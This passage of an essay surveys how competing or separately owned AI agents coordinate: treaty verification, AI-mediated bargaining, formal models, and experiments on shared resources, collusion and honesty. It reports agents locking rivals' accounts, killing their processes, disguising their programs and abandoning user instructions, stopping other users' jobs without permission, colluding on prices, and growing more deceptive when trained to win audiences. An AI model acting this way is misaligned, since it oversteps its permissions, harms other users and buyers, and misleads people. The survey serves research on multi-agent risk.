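In 2021, Carl Shulman expected such agreements, at least among a few great powers. Loyal AIs could make them easier to reach by testing thousands of drafts against what each side wants. They could also help verify claims without exposing secrets. In the territorial dispute described earlier, an AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine country A's forces, report only whether A was strong, and then be erased. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought have recommended speeding up work on negotiation and verification tools, so that the tools are ready before AI becomes most dangerous.

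*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Shulman, Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, describes a more drastic option for enforcement. The major powers could set up an institution run by AIs, design it to carry out their agreement, and give it the means to defend itself. It might then keep to the agreed terms, including any mistakes in them, for millions of years. Such an institution would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

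Davidson sees a circular problem in having countries verify each other's AIs. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect all of the other AI's training data and code for anything faked or hidden. The second country will refuse, because the inspecting AI, which nobody has verified either, might report back to its own government. The countries might start with a simple inspector whose code both can read in full, but it could check only simple things.

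The strongest commitments would also require leaders to give AIs control of their armed forces. Some leaders would refuse a deal with an enemy they consider wicked, even one that would benefit both sides. Duvenaud adds that clever AI diplomats might race to commit themselves first, and that weaker ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. Delay makes a deal even harder to reach, because a side that has pulled far ahead has less reason to sign.

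In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters against disease and software that engineers can prove secure. Groups that can easily protect themselves depend less on a treaty or a ruler, so they lose less when a deal isn't enforced. But these technologies do little about economic competition, where rivals can ruin each other without attacking.

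### Private bargains by the million

Treaties suit a few large parties, but some disputes involve thousands of people. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle privately if bargaining were cheap. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make bargaining cheap even in disputes of that size.

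Suppose a factory would gain $1 million from a change that costs each of 10,000 residents $60 in dirtier air, or $600,000 in total, and it needs their consent. That leaves $400,000 to share. If reaching a deal costs $50 per resident, bargaining would cost $500,000, more than there is to share, so no deal is made. If AI agents can bargain for $1 per resident, the factory can pay each resident $80 and still keep $190,000. Krier imagines agents making small deals like this all day. A delivery truck's agent weighs the fee for driving past the home of a child with asthma against the cost of another route, and the residents' agents waive the fee for a neighbour in labour.

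One resident can still hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests a club whose members each privately state the least they would accept. Software combines the figures into a single offer, and every member receives the same price. He says nobody gains by exaggerating, but that is true only if a member's own figure can't change the price. If three homeowners need 10, 20 and 30, the common price has to be 30, and the third can raise it to 40 by claiming to need 40, provided the developer is willing to pay 120 in total. His other remedy, an annual tax on whatever value an owner claims, works better because owners who exaggerate pay more tax.

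Who holds the rights at the start matters more than how clever the agents are. Suppose the dirty air costs each resident $150, or $1.5 million in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy their consent, so it doesn't pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must raise at least $1 million to stop it, or $100 each, and some families won't have $100 to spare. Krier leaves the assignment of these rights to existing law and democratic politics. He would also have states pay for poor people's agents, much as they pay for public defenders.

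Krier's scheme needs courts to make people keep their bargains, and he concedes that it can do little about someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen. His reliance on courts sets him apart from accelerationists, who want faster AI development with little central control. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that markets discipline sellers and prevent monopolies because buyers can go elsewhere. This protects buyers with money to spend, but it doesn't help the two firms that drop review, since the market rewards whichever drops it first. Krier objects that some accelerationists want to abolish the state, which his scheme needs to enforce contracts.

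Others are planning for such markets. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Alex Obadia (2026) pictures AI agents as faithful representatives that negotiate and verify deals for people. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, says much will depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only on one company's platform.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rules for an economy of AI agents. Every user's agent would get the same starting budget in auctions for scarce resources, so that rich users could not simply outbid everyone else. Agents would carry credentials that others could check, and barriers between their market and the wider economy would keep a crash from spreading. Baronchelli (2026) reports in *Who governs the swarm?* that the DeepMind researchers warn such an economy will emerge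 by accident on the present course. He adds that users authorise each bargain their agents make, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that thousands of bargains produce. A loyal agent can turn down a bad deal but can't change those terms alone.

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared an AI's goals to a contract, which can never cover every case. Courts and customs supply the rules that human contracts leave out, and Hadfield wants AIs that can recognise and follow such rules too. That would fix the enforcement problem, but these AIs would sometimes have to put the rules before their user. Krier accepts the same limit, since the agents he describes must put the law first.

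### Two formal results

Competition might also help people whose AIs are not loyal. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study one user who consults several AIs with different aims. In their example, a doctor asks AIs backed by rival drug companies. Each AI wants good treatment, but it also values the sale of its own company's drug, by an amount that can be written as b. If there are k companies and the doctor always picks one company's drug, exactly one AI gets this bonus. The average of the AIs' aims is therefore

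benefit to the patient + b/k.

The second term is the same whatever the doctor chooses, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as she does. The general condition is that some weighted mix of the AIs' aims, plus a constant, comes close to the user's own:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state of the world y.

Here u is the user's benefit, Uᵢ is the benefit to AI i, the weights wᵢ are never negative, c is the constant, and ε is a small error. Suppose all the AIs hold back a fact that would lead the doctor to a better choice. Revealing it would raise her benefit and therefore the weighted mix of the AIs' benefits. At least one AI would then gain by telling her, so silence is not an equilibrium.

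Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI, if such an AI could have led her to the best choice. A second version covers a user who sometimes chooses wrongly, as long as an aligned AI could have taught her roughly what each option is worth. In a third version, she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one, and the result holds without such a condition. All three versions assume that there is only one user, and that each company separately chooses how its AI will talk and commits to it in advance. Two rival firms, each with a loyal AI, are a different case because the users' own aims conflict.

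*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models trade among people and AIs. A fixed amount of money circulates, and each party chooses what share of its money to spend on other parties' goods. It keeps what it spends on its own goods, and gets the rest back only if others buy from it. Each party wants the most benefit per round in the long run.

Suppose two parties each start with half a unit of money. A unit brings a benefit of 1 when spent on one's own goods and 1.5 when spent on the other's. If they buy only from each other, each gets 0.75 per round, and if neither buys from the other, each gets 0.5. But if A stops buying from B while B keeps buying from A, all the money ends up with A, who gets 1 while B gets nothing. So both stop, although both would rather trade, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two parties buy from each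 other in equilibrium only if each values the other's goods at least twice as much as its own, and even then refusing to trade remains an equilibrium.

With more parties, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which the most capable AIs trade only with each other. These AIs have little reason to buy from weaker parties. The weaker parties buy nothing from them either, because the money they spent would not come back. The model has no taxes, and no prices that adjust to bring customers back. A company and its AIs can count as one party in the model, and on that reading the result fits Davidson's forecast better than Kulveit's, because the owners of the best AIs prosper together while everyone else lives on what they can make for one another.

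## What experiments with competing and separately owned agents have found

Language models now work well enough as agents for researchers to test how several of them interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to reach it. Conflict means agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any, which covers every outcome nobody wants. Experiments on conflict date back to at least 2017, when Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found that simple game-playing agents attacked each other more often when the apples they were collecting were scarce.

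### Agents on the same side

AIs can fail to coordinate even when they aren't competing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. Afterwards they failed in 31, although both followed their rules correctly and shared the goal of letting the ambulance through.

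Sharing a job can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AIs to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. When a team of nine copies of Claude Mythos Preview built the software, it caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than when one copy built it alone. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

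Team members were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they saw a problem they often treated it as someone else's responsibility. Putting one agent in charge of safety and writing down the safety requirements eliminated the difference. These agents shared a single task and had no separate principals, so the experiment shows how a team can lose track of a goal but doesn't test the effect of competition.

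Agents may also follow one another into a position they would not normally take. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of copies of the same model. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

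P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how readily it follows the majority. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 90% of the group already hold the second opinion, an agent picks the first only about 6% of the time, and the group stays with the second. De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it has settled on the opinion the model leans against. The agents were not acting on anyone's behalf, so nobody's interests were at stake.

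### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the most direct test of separately owned agents. It compared one AI serving everyone with a team of AIs, one for each person, in 77 scenarios where several people need the same limited resource. The experiments used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. One group of four had a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. In the second, four programmers want their fixes merged into a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all. In the third, patients with urgent problems call a clinic that is already full. A booking counts as a success only if the urgent patient is seen in time and the routine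 patient who gives up the slot gets another one. For the two Claude models, the first two rows of the table show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible, and the last row shows the share of successful bookings.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
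| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

When the agents sharing a computing budget couldn't message each other, Opus 5 teams reached only 7% and Sonnet 5 teams 2%. In the clinic, though, Opus 5 agents did better without messaging, succeeding 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could message each other. The agents without messaging could still read the shared patient notes and calendar.

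The share of agents that ever did anything also fell as computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents often responded to the shortage by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, but the scores measure the group's total, which can rise at one user's expense.

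In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every team run, the agent that placed the order had been sent a message about the request, but the message appeared in that agent's input before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. In about two thirds to three quarters of runs, the agents also edited each other's orders in ways that broke the request. In more than half of the Claude runs, another Claude model judged that the agents had made unfounded claims about people.

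### Why better instructions helped

Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on relevant information even when another caller supplied it, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, and Sonnet 5's rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. The single agent did not get these instructions and might have improved too. The clinic was just as full as before and every patient still had their own agent, so the improvement suggests that the users' interests could be reconciled.

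When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the harder scenarios, where the facts arrived over several calls, the agent handling the patient already had all the facts in 57% of the missed cases. These agents failed their own users, so they are not examples of loyal AIs that couldn't reach agreement. In the meal and travel tests, a simple check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the check.

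Other remedies worked by putting someone in charge. With an extra agent that had no jobs and was told to rank the others' jobs by value, computing teams of four and eight outscored the single agent. In the merge queue, telling everyone the release manager's priorities and dropping the last fix raised both Claude models to 97%. A common rule then decides whose work gives way, much as a government or a contract would. A better plan therefore existed for the group, though not necessarily one every user would have voted for, since someone's fix is left out. Still, the lower scores of larger computing teams coincided with tokens wasted on jobs that never finished, which helped no one.

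So poor coordination explains more of these results than conflicting interests do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the gaps may have changed. But we can't assume they have closed, because the sepsis teams did worst with the most capable model.

### When agents have incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the agents' instructions conflicted. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing each other's work, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

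98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic doesn't think general ability explains the difference, since its strongest models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. This ended the fight, but it meant the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In many of the truces, the agents asked a person to step in, which is easier to reconcile with loyalty to their users.

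In another Anthropic test, closer to Alexander's fish farms, the agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Communication didn't always prevent such failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could message each other, they all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment.

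Agents also have trouble managing renewable resources that they share. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of AIs share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the resource going in only 54% of runs.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues checked in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) whether such a collapse was avoidable. Four copies of one model each had to maintain their own electricity supply and could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled more slowly once it ran low. In the test with the greatest scarcity, demand was 20% above the reserve's maximum refill rate. The agents could have saved power or used less, but their early requests averaged 21% above that rate. By the seventh round, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents later had less power themselves.

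Unlike the two firms that drop review, these agents could have preserved the reserve just by planning better for themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that entirely selfish users would preserve it if the next round counted 0.95 times as much as the current one, but the agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future than that. Each agent had its own supply to protect but no human principal. They also couldn't communicate, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have agreed to ration the power.

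### What winning customers does to honesty

Competition may also change what an AI learns to do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or posts, a simulated audience picked the better one, and the models then trained on the winners. The summary of the results is striking:

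- In sales, a 6.3% gain came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.
- In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain means winning 56.3% of contests against the untrained model. The first two pairings combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales increased deception by only 5.7%, and the one that gained 4.9 points in elections increased disinformation by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The 188.6% rise starts from a low level, with the share of posts containing disinformation going from 1.66% to 4.79%. For the other model, disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful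 content still increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

A seller who wants honest advertising gets an AI that disobeys. If the seller cares only about sales, the AI is loyal but harms customers. Neither case is yet an outcome nobody wants, but it could become one if all the sellers train their AIs this way, because their gains would largely cancel out and the extra lies would remain. The results are weak evidence for this. Trained models beat untrained ones by up to 7.5 points, but when two trained versions met, neither won by more than 3.6. Sellers who would rather be honest would then have lost something and gained little, as in Alexander's traps.

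### Sellers that learn not to compete

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program estimates how much every price will earn in the long run, given what the sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, then updates the estimate for the price it chose based on the profit it made. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they cannot send messages.

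The programs consistently learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cuts its price, the other cuts too for a while, then both gradually raise their prices again. Each program therefore learns that cutting its price is unprofitable, for the same reason that the two firms can keep review when they meet repeatedly, though the programs' punishment is milder. Some economists doubt that the programs always learn this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that high prices can also result when programs stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

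There is also evidence from real markets. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In the 2020 version of the study, they found that where only two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. Adopters without local competitors did not raise their margins, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just improving estimates of demand.

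In Lee's experiment, four sellers each pay 1 for every unit they sell. When they compete, they charge about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they act as a single monopoly, they charge 2.05 and each earns 0.20. Buyers then pay 54% more, but every seller earns more, so this is not an outcome that nobody wants. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 for one round. If the others then go back to competing for good, the cut is profitable only when the seller values profit in the next round at most about half as much as profit in this one.

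Lee had cheap versions of four companies' language models act as sellers, told them to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate. Markets with only Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Lower prices would have been better for both the GPT sellers and their customers, so this was an outcome nobody wants.

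Anthropic ran a similar pricing game with three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices aren't necessarily high, since sellers with the same costs might also match each other in a price war. But the private agreements show that agents working for different sellers can quickly reach a deal when it is profitable. The boards in Critch's story needed the same ability to reach a deal, because they wanted one another to stop cutting meetings.

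This kind of collusion can be fragile. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient sellers run by language models kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. With three patient sellers the increase was 36%, but with five it was only 3%.

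How a company sets up its AI also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that models could keep prices high when they were given the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Models that were given only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

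Market rules for agents could use these findings, for example by limiting how much sellers see of each other's prices, which would protect buyers from price agreements. But such limits cannot apply everywhere, because the two firms that want to keep review need to see what the other is doing, and hiding it would make a useful safety agreement harder to maintain.
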